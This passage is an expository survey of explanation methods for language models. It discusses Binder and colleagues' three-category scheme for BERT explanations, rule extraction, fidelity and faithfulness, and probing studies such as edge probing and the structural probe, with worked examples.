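# Classifying explanation methods for language models: probing, rule extraction and other techniques

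## Terms needed to compare explanation methods

Explanation methods for language models present a model's behaviour in terms that people can understand. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from their context. Well-known examples are BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, and the GPT series. These networks use millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone why a model treated one word in a restaurant review as praise and ignored the next. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for explaining a model's behaviour, which are that users need grounds for trusting an output and developers need to find biases and faults.

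Efforts to explain neural networks are older than language models. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method for extracting readable rules from a neural network to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s before interest declined for a time. *Global reconstruction of language models with linguistic rules* (Binder, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) divides the literature on explaining BERT into methods that look for linguistic structure in a model's embeddings, methods that learn rules reproducing its outputs, and all others. The paper's own method learns rules, and the paper tests it on restaurant reviews from Yelp and laptop reviews from Amazon.

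### One sentence through BERT

One of their example sentences is "The fish was good!" Here "fish" is an aspect term, which names the thing under review, and "good" is a sentiment term, which expresses an opinion of it. A restaurant that collects such reviews may want to identify both kinds of term.

A program first cuts the sentence into tokens, the units the model handles: "The", "fish", "was", "good" and "!". *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Some are fragments of words, so the name of an unusual dish may take up several tokens. BERT then replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers. This input embedding is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one that shows which text the token belongs to when the input is a pair of texts. At this stage, the token vector for "good" is the same in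 every sentence.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. The smaller of the two BERT versions in the 2018 paper has 12 layers, 768 numbers per embedding and 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each layer computes a new embedding for every token by self-attention, an operation that mixes a weighted share of the other tokens' embeddings into each token's own. In BERT this works in both directions, so the embedding for "fish" can take up information from "good", two tokens later. The input and the 12 layers together give 65 embeddings for the five tokens, or 49,920 numbers, none of which has a labeled meaning.

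An output layer turns the last embedding of each token into a score for every possible label, and the token receives the label with the highest score. Binder and colleagues treat aspect terms and sentiment terms as two separate tasks. In the aspect task, "fish" receives the label "aspect term" and the other four tokens receive the label "not an aspect term". In the sentiment task, only "good" receives the positive label.

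BERT is trained in two stages. Pre-training uses books and English Wikipedia. It picks 15 percent of the tokens at random, masks most of them, and adjusts the model's parameters to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. Fine-tuning then adds the output layer and continues training on examples that people have labelled for the task.

Generative models such as GPT produce text one token at a time. Each token can use information only from the tokens to its left, so the vector for "fish" would contain nothing from a later "good". Users who want labels from such a model usually ask for them in a prompt and read them in the reply, often without any further training.

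### How explanation methods differ

An intrinsic method builds readability into the model, such as by pruning the network or changing its training objective. A post-hoc method explains a trained model without changing it. Binder and colleagues chose a post-hoc method because BERT would need extreme simplification to become readable, and such restrictions usually reduce performance. Researchers define "intrinsic" differently, though. El Mekkaoui and colleagues apply it to any rule extraction that requires a simpler network. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) uses it for components of the architecture or the training objective, and describes these as making other explanations clearer without explaining anything on their own.

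Local and global explanations differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the label on "good" in a particular sentence. A global explanation concerns the model as a whole, but authors use the term differently. Zhao and colleagues use it for an explanation of how the model works overall, including what it has learned about language. Binder and colleagues mean a single surrogate, a simple and readable model that reproduces all of the complex model's predictions on a task. They want a single surrogate because a company that labels new reviews every day cannot check a separate explanation for each one. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a property such as part of speech from embeddings, can therefore contribute to a global explanation in Zhao's sense but falls outside Binder's definition. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also list an older survey of rule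 extraction that used "global" and "local" to distinguish methods that ignore the inside of the network from methods that use it.

In 1995, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle gave the two sides of that contrast the names now in use, pedagogical and decompositional extraction. In pedagogical extraction, a program feeds the network inputs, records the outputs and learns rules that connect the two, without examining the network's internals. Decompositional extraction finds rules for each hidden and output unit in terms of the units that feed into it, then chains these rules together from input to output. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that this approach assumes each unit's activation falls into a few discrete values.

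Andrews, Diederich and Tickle also allowed for a mixed type, the eclectic one. As *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* quotes them, an eclectic technique uses knowledge of the network's architecture or weights "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm". Contreras, Schumacher and Calvaresi (2022), in *Integration of local and global features explanation with global rules extraction*, give an example of each type:

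- TREPAN is pedagogical. It queries the network and grows a decision tree from the answers.
- FERNN is decompositional. It approximates the activation function of every hidden unit by straight segments and reads rules off the segments, and it works only on networks with one hidden layer.
- ECLAIRE is eclectic. It learns rules from the values in each hidden layer to the network's output, then substitutes until every condition refers to an input feature.

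Binder and colleagues mention only pedagogical and decompositional extraction. They reject decompositional extraction for BERT because a chain of rules through all the hidden layers would be about as hard to read as the network itself.

### Opaque, interpretable and comprehensible systems

*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) classifies systems rather than explanation methods. In an opaque system, the user can't tell how inputs lead to outputs, either because the owner keeps the workings secret or because inspecting them yields no insight. In an interpretable system, the user can see and understand the mathematics that maps inputs to outputs, as in a linear regression with one weight per feature. A comprehensible system produces symbols along with its output, such as words or pictures, which the user relies on to relate the input to the output.

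A comprehensible system can still be opaque. Doran and colleagues compare it to a doctor who tells a patient the main indicators behind a diagnosis without explaining how the tests work. They also stress that comprehension depends partly on the user, so the same symbols may be enough for one person and meaningless to another.

By this scheme BERT is opaque. A short list of rules that imitates BERT is interpretable, but it does not make BERT itself interpretable. Binder and colleagues describe their aim as "comprehensible", but they loosen the definition slightly by accepting rules that a separate program learns afterwards, whereas Doran and colleagues mean symbols that the system itself emits. Binder and colleagues keep the 2017 paper's warning that rules show how a decision comes about but not why, so they write of "reconstructing" BERT rather than explaining it.

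*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) drops the distinction as unnecessary in practice, arguing that a model's hidden workings limit how accurately an explanation can describe it, and that a measure of fidelity already captures this limit. This argument holds only if fidelity measures more than whether the explanation's outputs match the model's, which it usually does not in rule extraction.

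"Comprehensibility" also has a narrower, countable meaning in that literature. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define it by the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule. Binder and colleagues count the rules and the distinct values in their conditions, with lower counts meaning higher comprehensibility. Such counts are easy to compare, but they leave out the reader, on whom comprehensibility depends in Doran and colleagues' account.

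### Six linguistic building blocks

Binder and colleagues write most of the conditions in their rules in terms of linguistic building blocks, which are labels from linguistic analysis that attach to one token or to a pair of tokens. A rule that names particular words, such as "fish is an aspect term", would cover little beyond those words.

| Building block | Attaches to | Information | Example |
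|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | one token | grammatical class | "fish" is a noun |
| Synset | one token | the group of words that share its meaning in this context | "nice" belongs to a group meaning "pleasant" or "agreeable" |
| Dependency | a pair | grammatical relation | "fish" is the nominal subject of "good" |
| Semantic role | a pair | part that one token plays in the event that the other names | in "he smiled", "he" is the agent |
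| Coreference | a pair | whether both refer to the same entity | "waiter" and "he" in "The waiter was nice, he smiled" |
| Proximity | a pair | distance in tokens | "fish" and "good" are 2 apart |

Binder and colleagues mislabel a dependency in their overview of the building blocks. They label the relation between "waiter" and "nice" as an adjectival modifier in a sentence where the waiter "was nice". That label would suit "the nice waiter", but with the verb in between, the relation is nominal subject, which they correctly assign to "fish" and "good" elsewhere in the paper.

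BERT receives none of these labels. Binder and colleagues took parts of speech and dependencies from a toolkit called Stanza, semantic roles and coreference from AllenNLP, and synsets from WordNet, a lexical database. A mistake by one of these tools can make a sensible rule fail. A label such as a dependency relation serves as a condition in a rule, but in probing, researchers try to predict it from the embeddings.

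### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with those of the model it imitates. Binder and colleagues calculate it separately for each label. Let M be the set of tokens to which the model gives the label, and R the set to which the rules give it. Then:

- precision = |M ∩ R| / |R|, the share of the rules' labels that match the model's
- recall = |M ∩ R| / |M|, the share of the model's labels that the rules recover
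- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose BERT labels 100 tokens as sentiment terms, the rules label 90, and 72 tokens are in both sets. Precision is 72/90 = 0.80 and recall is 72/100 = 0.72. F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.72 / 1.52, or about 0.76.

Counting how often rules and model agree would make the rules look better than they are, because most words in a review express no opinion. In the Yelp sample of Binder and colleagues, BERT labelled 8 percent of the tokens as sentiment terms. Rules that never applied this label would agree with BERT on 92 percent of tokens and have a recall of zero. At the same rate, the worked case would have 1,250 tokens, including its 100 sentiment terms. The rules miss 28 of these terms and label 18 tokens that BERT does not, so they disagree with BERT on 46 tokens. Their agreement is therefore 96 percent, while their F1 is 0.76.

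Some papers measure fidelity with F1, but El Mekkaoui and colleagues define it as accuracy against the network's predictions. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists other variants: some authors calculate fidelity per class, some use the precision of a single rule, and for local surrogates some count only inputs close to the one being explained. Fidelity figures are comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula.

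Fidelity measures agreement with the model, not with the true labels. If BERT wrongly labels "fish" as a sentiment term and a rule repeats the error, fidelity rises. This is useful to an auditor, because a surrogate that corrected the model's mistakes would hide them. However, high fidelity is not evidence of good predictions. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports regression experiments in which linear surrogates closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the data less well than the network did. In some cases, they also did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

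### Fidelity and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. According to the paper, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps both terms and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps a person reach a goal, such as making a better decision.

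A surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still be unfaithful. For example, a rule might label a noun as an aspect term whenever it is the nominal subject of an adjective. The rule and BERT agree on "The fish was good!", but BERT may have used a different method. Perhaps "fish" was an aspect term so often in the fine-tuning reviews that BERT labels it based on the word alone. Fidelity scores can reveal this difference only if the test data contain sentences on which the two methods lead to different labels.

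Recent work on language models supports keeping the two ideas separate. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses open models as stand-ins for closed ones, which outsiders cannot inspect, and compares the two at several levels. Neither agreement in predictions nor agreement in mechanism guaranteed agreement in attribution, meaning how much each part of the input contributed to the output. These surrogates are language models, so the result does not carry over directly to lists of rules. But a list of rules has far less in common with the model it imitates, so it would be odd to expect more from it.

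The literature uses these terms less consistently than the definitions above suggest. *Unifying VXAI* classifies the agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the model's as "output faithfulness", and names "fidelity" as the quality being measured. Readers therefore need to check whether an author compared outputs or investigated the model's computation. Comparing outputs is much easier because it requires only two lists of labels. No list of a model's true reasons exists, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, and those tests need checking too. Part of Sun's thesis examines how reliable existing faithfulness measures are for chain-of-thought explanations, which are the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer.

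## The three families and the stated exclusions

Binder and colleagues present their three categories in a related-work section about one page long. They begin with their own goal, which is to reconstruct BERT's predictions with pedagogical rules composed of linguistic building blocks, and they derive the categories from the parts of that goal:

- Category A contains methods that analyse language models in terms of linguistic building blocks.
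- Category B contains methods that reconstruct language models with pedagogical rules.
- Category C contains methods that explain language models with other techniques.

### The works in each category

The works in category A use a model's embeddings or other internal states to predict building blocks, such as a word's part of speech. Researchers treat a successful prediction as a sign that the embeddings encode the building block. Binder and colleagues cite eight such works, all from 2018 and 2019. Peters and colleagues (2018) studied ELMo, a language model released shortly before BERT, and Tenney and colleagues published two studies of BERT in 2019. Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for syntax in embeddings, and Coenen and colleagues (2019) examined the geometry of BERT's embeddings. Kim and colleagues (2019) studied function words, such as prepositions. Jumelet and Hupkes (2018) studied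 negative polarity items, words like "ever" that occur mostly in negative sentences and questions. Van Aken and colleagues (2019) examined layer by layer how BERT answers questions.

Category B has only two works. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) wrote a separate if-then rule for each prediction of a model based on a recurrent network, an older design that processes text one word at a time. Szczepański and colleagues (2021) built on this work to explain how a BERT model detects fake news on social media.

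Category C contains five works. Malkiel and colleagues (2022) highlight the word pairs that matter most when a BERT-based model judges two reviews to be similar. Brasoveanu and Andonie (2022) visualise neuron activations in the hidden layers. Kokalj and colleagues (2021) adapt SHAP, a general method for scoring how much each feature contributes to a prediction, to language models. Binder and colleagues say that Ali and colleagues (2022) and Liu and colleagues (2021) score words using attention weights, the proportions in which self-attention mixes embeddings.

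| Category | Works | In common with Binder and colleagues' method | Their reason why it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coenen and colleagues; Hewitt and Manning; Jumelet and Hupkes; Kim and colleagues; Peters and colleagues; Tenney and colleagues (two works); van Aken and colleagues | linguistic building blocks | analyses embeddings and does not reconstruct predictions |
| B | Ribeiro and colleagues; Szczepański and colleagues | pedagogical rules | explains one prediction at a time, with rules that name specific words and use little context |
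| C | Ali and colleagues; Brasoveanu and Andonie; Kokalj and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; Malkiel and colleagues | predictions of language models | explains one prediction at a time, without rules or building blocks |

These reasons depend on what Binder and colleagues want from an explanation. They are thinking of companies that use BERT to analyse reviews, run chatbots, process financial documents or filter job applications. Such a company may have to show, for example, that its model does not discriminate by gender or origin. It acts on the model's predictions, so it has to justify them. Evidence that an embedding encodes parts of speech does not justify the label the model gives to any word.

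The works in category B do explain predictions, but their rules use no context beyond the previous word. In "The fish was good!", such a rule for "good" could refer to "was" but not to "fish". The rules also refer to specific words, so each covers few sentences.

### What the scheme leaves out

Binder and colleagues exclude two groups of methods for being "without any focus on language models". The first group consists of general rule-based methods, for which they refer to a 2018 survey by Adadi and Berrada. The second consists of methods that rely on a simple bag-of-words analysis, and their two examples are Ramon and colleagues (2020) and Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018). A bag-of-words represents a text by which words occur in it and how often, ignoring their order, so "the fish was good, not the soup" and "the soup was good, not the fish" have the same bag-of-words.

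This reason concerns what researchers have applied a method to, not how it works. Ribeiro and colleagues call their rules "model-agnostic" in their paper's title, meaning that the method works with any kind of model. By that description it is a general rule-based method, but it appears in category B because they used it on recurrent language models.

*Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, by Sushil and colleagues, is also excluded, although its title refers to global rules, which Binder and colleagues find missing in category B. Binder and colleagues even cite it to support using F1 to measure fidelity. This excluded work is therefore closer to their own method in form and scope than any of the 15 works they include.

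### Why the authors needed the categories

Binder and colleagues use the scheme to show the gap their method is meant to fill. Researchers had used building blocks to study embeddings (category A) and rules to explain single predictions (category B), but none of the cited works combined the two in one explanation of all a model's predictions. They present their method as, to the best of their knowledge, the first global method to reconstruct the token-level predictions of language models with linguistic rules.

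Without the qualifiers "token-level", "linguistic" and "language models", that claim would also fit the 2018 paper by Sushil and colleagues. Including that paper would have made the gap look narrower but would not have closed it, because a bag-of-words representation contains no grammatical relations.

The scheme would have obvious faults if it were meant as a survey. Binder and colleagues do not describe how they searched for the 15 works or why they chose them, so the number of works in each category does not indicate how much research exists. The two works in category B, for instance, do not show that hardly anyone extracts rules from neural networks. By comparison, *Explainable artificial intelligence in information systems* (Brasse, Broder and colleagues, 2023), a literature review in the same journal, is based on a structured search that produced 180 papers.

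Category C would be the weakest part of a survey because it contains whatever doesn't fit the other two. Its members, such as attention scores and pictures of neuron activations, have little in common except that they don't use rules. This doesn't matter for finding a gap, because Binder and colleagues can reject all five works for the same reasons.

### Four questions behind the three categories

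The descriptions of the categories combine the answers to four questions:

- **Object:** does the method explain embeddings or predictions?
- **Form:** does it express the explanation as rules or in some other way?
- **Scope:** is the explanation local or global?
- **Vocabulary:** does the explanation refer to particular words or to linguistic categories, such as "noun"?

Changing the answer to just one of these questions can alter the result considerably. Binder and colleagues' own experiments show this for vocabulary. They tried to reconstruct BERT's sentiment terms in restaurant reviews with rules that each name one word, such as "flavorful is a sentiment term", and needed 757 rules to reach an F1 of 0.77. When each rule named one linguistic category instead, 15 rules reached an F1 of 0.66. Both sets consist of global rules about predictions, so the three-category scheme puts them in the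 same category.

Four questions with two possible answers each give 16 combinations. The grid below places the works in the three categories according to Binder and colleagues' descriptions, and the work by Sushil and colleagues according to its title and its use of a bag of words.

| Object and form | Local, words | Local, linguistic categories | Global, words | Global, linguistic categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
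| Embeddings, rules | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Embeddings, other form | empty | empty | empty | the eight works in category A |
| Predictions, rules | Ribeiro and colleagues; Szczepański and colleagues | empty | Binder and colleagues' rules with words; Sushil and colleagues (excluded) | Binder and colleagues' rules with linguistic categories |
| Predictions, other form | the five works in category C | empty | empty | empty |

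Category A belongs under "global" only because its results are global in Zhao and colleagues' broader sense of the word. Binder and colleagues assign the category no scope.

The vocabulary columns are also a simplification, because some of Binder and colleagues' rules combine particular words with a grammatical relation. For example, one rule labels "friendly" as a sentiment term if its subject is "John".

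Each of the three categories occupies a single cell, so the scheme sorts these 15 works cleanly. But some categories differ more than others. B and C differ only in form, A and C differ in object, scope and vocabulary, and A and B differ on all four questions. If a user found the rules in category B more helpful than the results in category A, nobody could tell from this comparison alone whether the rules were the reason. The user might have wanted an explanation of a prediction, whatever its form.

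### Empty cells and double memberships

Eleven of the 16 cells are empty, for different reasons. Four of them would hold rules about embeddings. The cited works include no such rules, probably because the unlabelled numbers in an embedding would not make readable conditions.

The cell for local rules with linguistic categories is easier to fill, because a global set of rules also yields local explanations. For example, BERT labels "friendly" as a sentiment term in the review sentence "Moreover, John is friendly and welcoming." One of Binder and colleagues' global rules gives this label to any adjective whose subject is a proper noun, so it also explains the label in this sentence. A local rule does not provide a global explanation unless someone tests how far it holds in other sentences.

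Two more empty cells would hold global explanations of predictions in a form other than rules. Such research exists, although Binder and colleagues cite none of it in category C. For example, *Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations* proposes T-EBAnO, a method that provides both local and global explanations.

The categories are not mutually exclusive. The clearest case is Binder and colleagues' own method, which analyses a language model in terms of building blocks, as in category A, and reconstructs it with pedagogical rules, as in category B. The overlap does not weaken their argument, because this combination is the gap they set out to fill.

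Other cases arise because the same technique can serve different purposes. Coenen and colleagues' visualisation of BERT's embeddings is in category A. Brasoveanu and Andonie's visualisation of neuron activations, which are also internal states, is in category C because Binder and colleagues describe its aim as explaining specific predictions. *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, by van Aken and colleagues, is in category A for its analysis of layers, although its title refers to a task on which BERT makes predictions.

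Category A also includes work by Jumelet and Hupkes on negative polarity items and by Kim and colleagues on function words. Neither topic is among the six building blocks that Binder and colleagues define, so these works fit only if "building block" covers any linguistic property. This broader reading suits the category better, since researchers can use the same approach for many properties that would make poor conditions in a rule about restaurant reviews.

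### Later use of the scheme

Web searches found no later paper that adopts the three categories, but one may still exist because the searches did not include a citation index. The only text they found that cites the paper is *Explainable and responsible artificial intelligence* (Meske, Abedin and colleagues, 2022), the editorial of the journal issue in which the paper appeared. The editorial summarises the rule-based method and the trade-off between fidelity and comprehensibility but does not mention the categories. This is weak evidence either way, because the editorial gives each paper in the issue only a paragraph.

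Brasse and colleagues group explanation methods differently, by scope and by model dependency. Model dependency is whether a method uses the internal components of a particular kind of model or works with many kinds without using them. Scope is the only one of the four questions behind Binder and colleagues' categories that appears in this grouping. Model dependency would separate pedagogical rules from pictures of neuron activations, because only the pictures require access to the hidden layers. Brasse and colleagues were probably not judging the three categories when they chose their grouping, since they submitted their review in July 2022, before Binder and colleagues' paper came out. However, Mathias Klier, who co-wrote the review, also co-wrote the editorial and so knew the paper before the review appeared in 2023.

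*Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) is a more recent systematic review of research on transformers, the type of network that includes BERT and the GPT models. Its subject, which it calls "linguistic interpretability", was defined independently but corresponds to Category A. The review credits work such as Hewitt and Manning's with starting this research, whose central question is whether models acquire an internal knowledge of syntax, morphology and semantics similar to that of human speakers. Binder and colleagues drew the same boundary, but they did so to set aside research on what embeddings contain.

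## Probing: finding linguistic structure in embeddings

A pre-trained model like BERT is used for many tasks, and its embeddings carry what it learned in pre-training into each one. This makes them the obvious place for researchers to look for general knowledge of a language. A surrogate that imitates BERT on restaurant reviews, by contrast, describes only how BERT labels those reviews.

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, give evidence that embeddings contain this knowledge. They built systems for four tasks, including finding names in news reports and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and varied only the input word vectors. One version used GloVe, an older set of vectors in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. The others used embeddings from language models whose parameters stayed fixed. All of these versions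 performed better than the GloVe version on every task, in most cases with 13 to 25 percent fewer errors.

There is also reason to expect embeddings to encode grammar in particular. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food." The text is likely to continue with the chef stocking up and returning to the restaurant, and much less likely to continue with the chef finding no food and trying the next store. But the sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", so a model that didn't use grammar could easily predict the wrong continuation. Training to predict text therefore favours embeddings that show who was out of food.

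*Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to probe models that answer prompts. When such a model answers a grammar question wrongly, it may lack the grammatical knowledge or it may have failed to follow the instruction, and its reply doesn't show which. Testing its embeddings avoids this ambiguity because it involves no instruction.

### The probing procedure

A typical probing study has five steps:

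1. Choose a property, such as part of speech, and a collection of sentences that people have labelled for it.
2. Freeze the language model, run the sentences through it and store the embeddings of every layer.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the embeddings of one layer.
4. Test the classifier on sentences that it did not see in training.
5. Repeat this for the other layers and for a baseline, such as vectors that contain no context.

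The classifier can be very simple. A linear probe for part of speech calculates a score for each label by multiplying each number in the embedding by a learned weight, then adding the results and a constant. With 768 numbers per embedding and 17 parts of speech, it has 17 × 768 + 17 = 13,073 parameters, compared with 110 million in the smaller BERT model.

The model is frozen because further training could change the embeddings to suit the test. The probe is small because a large one might learn to infer the property from other information. Even so, a probe only shows whether a property is present in a form that this kind of probe can extract, as Hewitt's post points out.

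The baseline matters because a probe can guess many labels from the word alone. "The", for example, is an article in almost any sentence. In one set of tests on BERT, a probe labeled 89 percent of tokens with the right part of speech using only the input embeddings. A score of 97 percent from a later layer is therefore weaker evidence that the layer encodes context than it seems.

Peters and colleagues applied linear probes to language models of three designs. Part-of-speech accuracy was between 97.2 and 97.4 percent for all of them and peaked in one of the lowest three layers. They also probed for constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence, by combining the embeddings of a phrase's first and last words. These probes reached an F1 of nearly 80 percent at the best layers, compared with 18.1 percent for GloVe vectors. The best layers for constituents were never below the best layer for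 part of speech, which makes sense because identifying a phrase takes more context than classifying a word.

### Edge probing

Many linguistic properties concern a pair of words, so a probe that looks at one token cannot predict them. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia et al., 2019) introduced edge probing, which puts eight labelling tasks into one format so that the same kind of classifier can handle them all. Each example consists of a sentence, one or two spans of tokens in it, and a label. In "The fish was good!", the spans could be "fish" and "good" and the label "nominal subject".

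The probe receives only the embeddings inside the spans. It reduces each span to one vector with a learned weighted average, joins the two vectors and passes them through a small two-layer network, which outputs a probability for every label. In the example, the probe doesn't receive the embeddings of "The" or "was", so any information about the rest of the sentence has to come from the embeddings of "fish" and "good".

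Tenney and colleagues tested ELMo, the first GPT, CoVe and two sizes of BERT. CoVe learned its embeddings from translation. Most of the labels came from OntoNotes, a large annotated collection of texts. As a baseline, they trained the same probe on each model's context-free word vectors. The table gives F1 scores for the larger BERT, which has 24 layers. The last column, calculated from these scores, shows how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score is closed by using context.

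| Task | Example | Without context | With context | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" is a noun | 88.1 | 96.9 | 74% |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 | 58% |
| Dependencies | "atmosphere" is the subject of "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun" | 80.2 | 95.4 | 77% |
| Named entities | "Disney" is an organisation | 91.8 | 96.5 | 57% |
| Semantic roles | Mary is the pusher in "Mary pushed John" | 76.5 | 92.3 | 67% |
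| Coreference, ordinary text | "it" refers to "Disney" | 75.7 | 91.4 | 65% |
| Coreference, hard pronouns | "they" refers to "characters" in "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy" | 53.0 | 61.4 | 18% |
| Proto-roles, first dataset | Mary is aware of pushing John | 79.6 | 85.8 | 30% |
| Proto-roles, second dataset | as above | 81.6 | 84.1 | 14% |
| Relations between things | water pressure caused the burst | 56.2 | 82.4 | 60% |

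Tenney and colleagues conclude that embeddings encode syntax more than meaning, and they cite coreference as a task that benefits less from context. ELMo's results fit this conclusion, since context added 15.4 points on constituents and 8.7 on coreference in ordinary text. The larger BERT's results fit it less well, because context added 15.7 points on coreference, slightly more than on dependencies. BERT's clear weaknesses are limited to proto-roles, which describe the participants in an event (for example, whether they were aware of it), and pronouns that grammar leaves ambiguous. Scores for those pronouns varied so much between runs that even the 8-point gain is uncertain.

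A probe can also score high on a task about meaning by relying on individual words. For example, the word "caused" strongly suggests that a sentence describes a cause and its effect. When Tenney and colleagues gave the baseline probe a bag-of-words of the sentence, it achieved more than 70 percent of the improvement on relations that ELMo's full embeddings bring.

They also tested a copy of ELMo with random weights above the word vectors to measure how much of ELMo's advantage comes from training. This copy still beat the context-free baseline, because even random weights mix information from neighbouring words into each embedding, but training accounted for over 70 percent of the total improvement. They also let the baseline probe use two neighbouring words on each side, which closed 79 percent of the average gap to ELMo and the whole gap on constituents. Much of the syntactic information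 in ELMo's embeddings is therefore information about nearby words. The trained model did better over longer distances. Its dependency score fell by only 7 points between adjacent words and words eight tokens apart, while the scores of the simpler probes dropped quickly.

### The order of the layers

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used the eight tasks to find where in BERT each kind of information appears. Older language software worked as a pipeline, in which one program labelled parts of speech, the next identified grammatical structure, and later ones dealt with meaning. The paper examined whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

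Their first measure gives the probe a weighted average of all layers, with weights that it learns during training. A large weight suggests that the layer is useful for the task. Their second measure adds the layers one at a time and records how much F1 improves with each. If Δₗ is the improvement from adding layer ℓ, the expected layer is:

expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δₗ / Σ Δₗ, summed over all layers above the input

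Suppose F1 is 80 with the input embeddings alone, 90 after adding layer 1, 94 after layer 2 and 95 after layer 3, with no change after that. The expected layer is (1×10 + 2×4 + 3×1) / 15 = 1.4.

On both measures, part of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The smaller BERT had roughly the same order. In the 24-layer model, however, F1 improved most in layers 1 to 7 for many tasks, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute this difference to easy examples that a probe can solve at early layers from shallow statistics. For relations and proto-roles, the weights were spread almost evenly over the network, so BERT does not represent them at one particular layer.

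The order also holds only on average, and individual sentences often depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on early layers label "toronto" as a place. Probes on later layers identify it as the thing being "smoked", and the entity label then changes to organisation, which is correct because the sentence is about a sports team. Here, a semantic role seems to affect a more basic label, which a strict pipeline would not allow.

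### The structural probe

Edge probing gives the probe two spans and trains it to predict the label, so it does not test whether the embeddings show which words are connected. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the embeddings encode the whole parse tree, in which every word except the root is attached to the word it depends on.

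The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is 1 link from "was", and "store" is 4 links away, through "to", "ran" and "chef". Anyone who knows the distance between every pair of words can draw the tree by connecting the pairs at distance 1.

Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis is that these distances are present in the embeddings after a suitable linear transformation, a matrix B that is the same for every sentence. For words i and j with embeddings hᵢ and hⱼ, the squared distance is:

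d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

The probe subtracts one word's embedding from the other's, multiplies the difference by B, and sums the squares of the resulting numbers. Training adjusts B to bring this sum as close as possible to the number of links between the two words in the tree, across all word pairs in each training sentence.

Here is a small invented example with three numbers per embedding:

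- chef = (0, 0, 5)
- was = (1, 0, −4)
- store = (0, 1.73, 5)

Without a transformation, the squared distance between "chef" and "was" is 1² + 0² + 9² = 82, and between "chef" and "store" it is 1.73², or about 3, so "chef" seems closer to "store". If B keeps the first two numbers and drops the third, which might encode something other than syntax, the squared distances match the distances in the tree: 1 between "chef" and "was", 3 between "chef" and "store", and 1 + 3 = 4 between "was" and "store".

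Hewitt and Manning squared the distances because this worked better in practice, and geometry may explain why. Three words that depend on the same word are each 1 link from it and 2 links from one another. With ordinary distances, the shared word would have to lie halfway between each pair, which is impossible for three different points. With squared distances, the three words can each lie one unit from the shared word, in directions at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between any two is 1 + 1 = 2.

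A second probe predicts each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root, from the squared length of its transformed embedding. Depth shows which of two linked words depends on the other, which distance does not, because the dependent word is always the deeper one.

The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with hand-made parse trees. The table shows how many links each method recovered, ignoring their direction, and how often it identified the root.

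| Source of the tree | Links correct | Root correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Averages of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors after a random, untrained layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

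The comparison with the random layer is the most informative, because that layer can combine words as ELMo does but has none of its training. The larger BERT recovers almost 23 percentage points more links than the random layer. The information is also compact, since the embeddings have 768 or 1,024 dimensions, but allowing more than 64 or 128 after the transformation did not improve the trees.

Hewitt and Manning take the results as evidence that the models embed entire syntax trees. At 82.5 percent accuracy, though, a 20-word sentence with 19 links would contain about three wrong links on average. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* shows trees that attach "the" to a verb, which no ordinary parser would do. The same trees keep subjects close to their verbs even when several other nouns come between them, so the probe finds more than word order.

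Hewitt and Manning's main aim, however, was to test one precise claim about geometry rather than to maximise accuracy. They expect that a deep neural network would recover better trees from the same embeddings, but its success would be weaker evidence of how the embeddings are organised. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* observes that other researchers often cite such work as proof that BERT has extensive syntactic knowledge, a stronger conclusion than Hewitt and Manning drew.

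### Studies that go beyond a labelled probe

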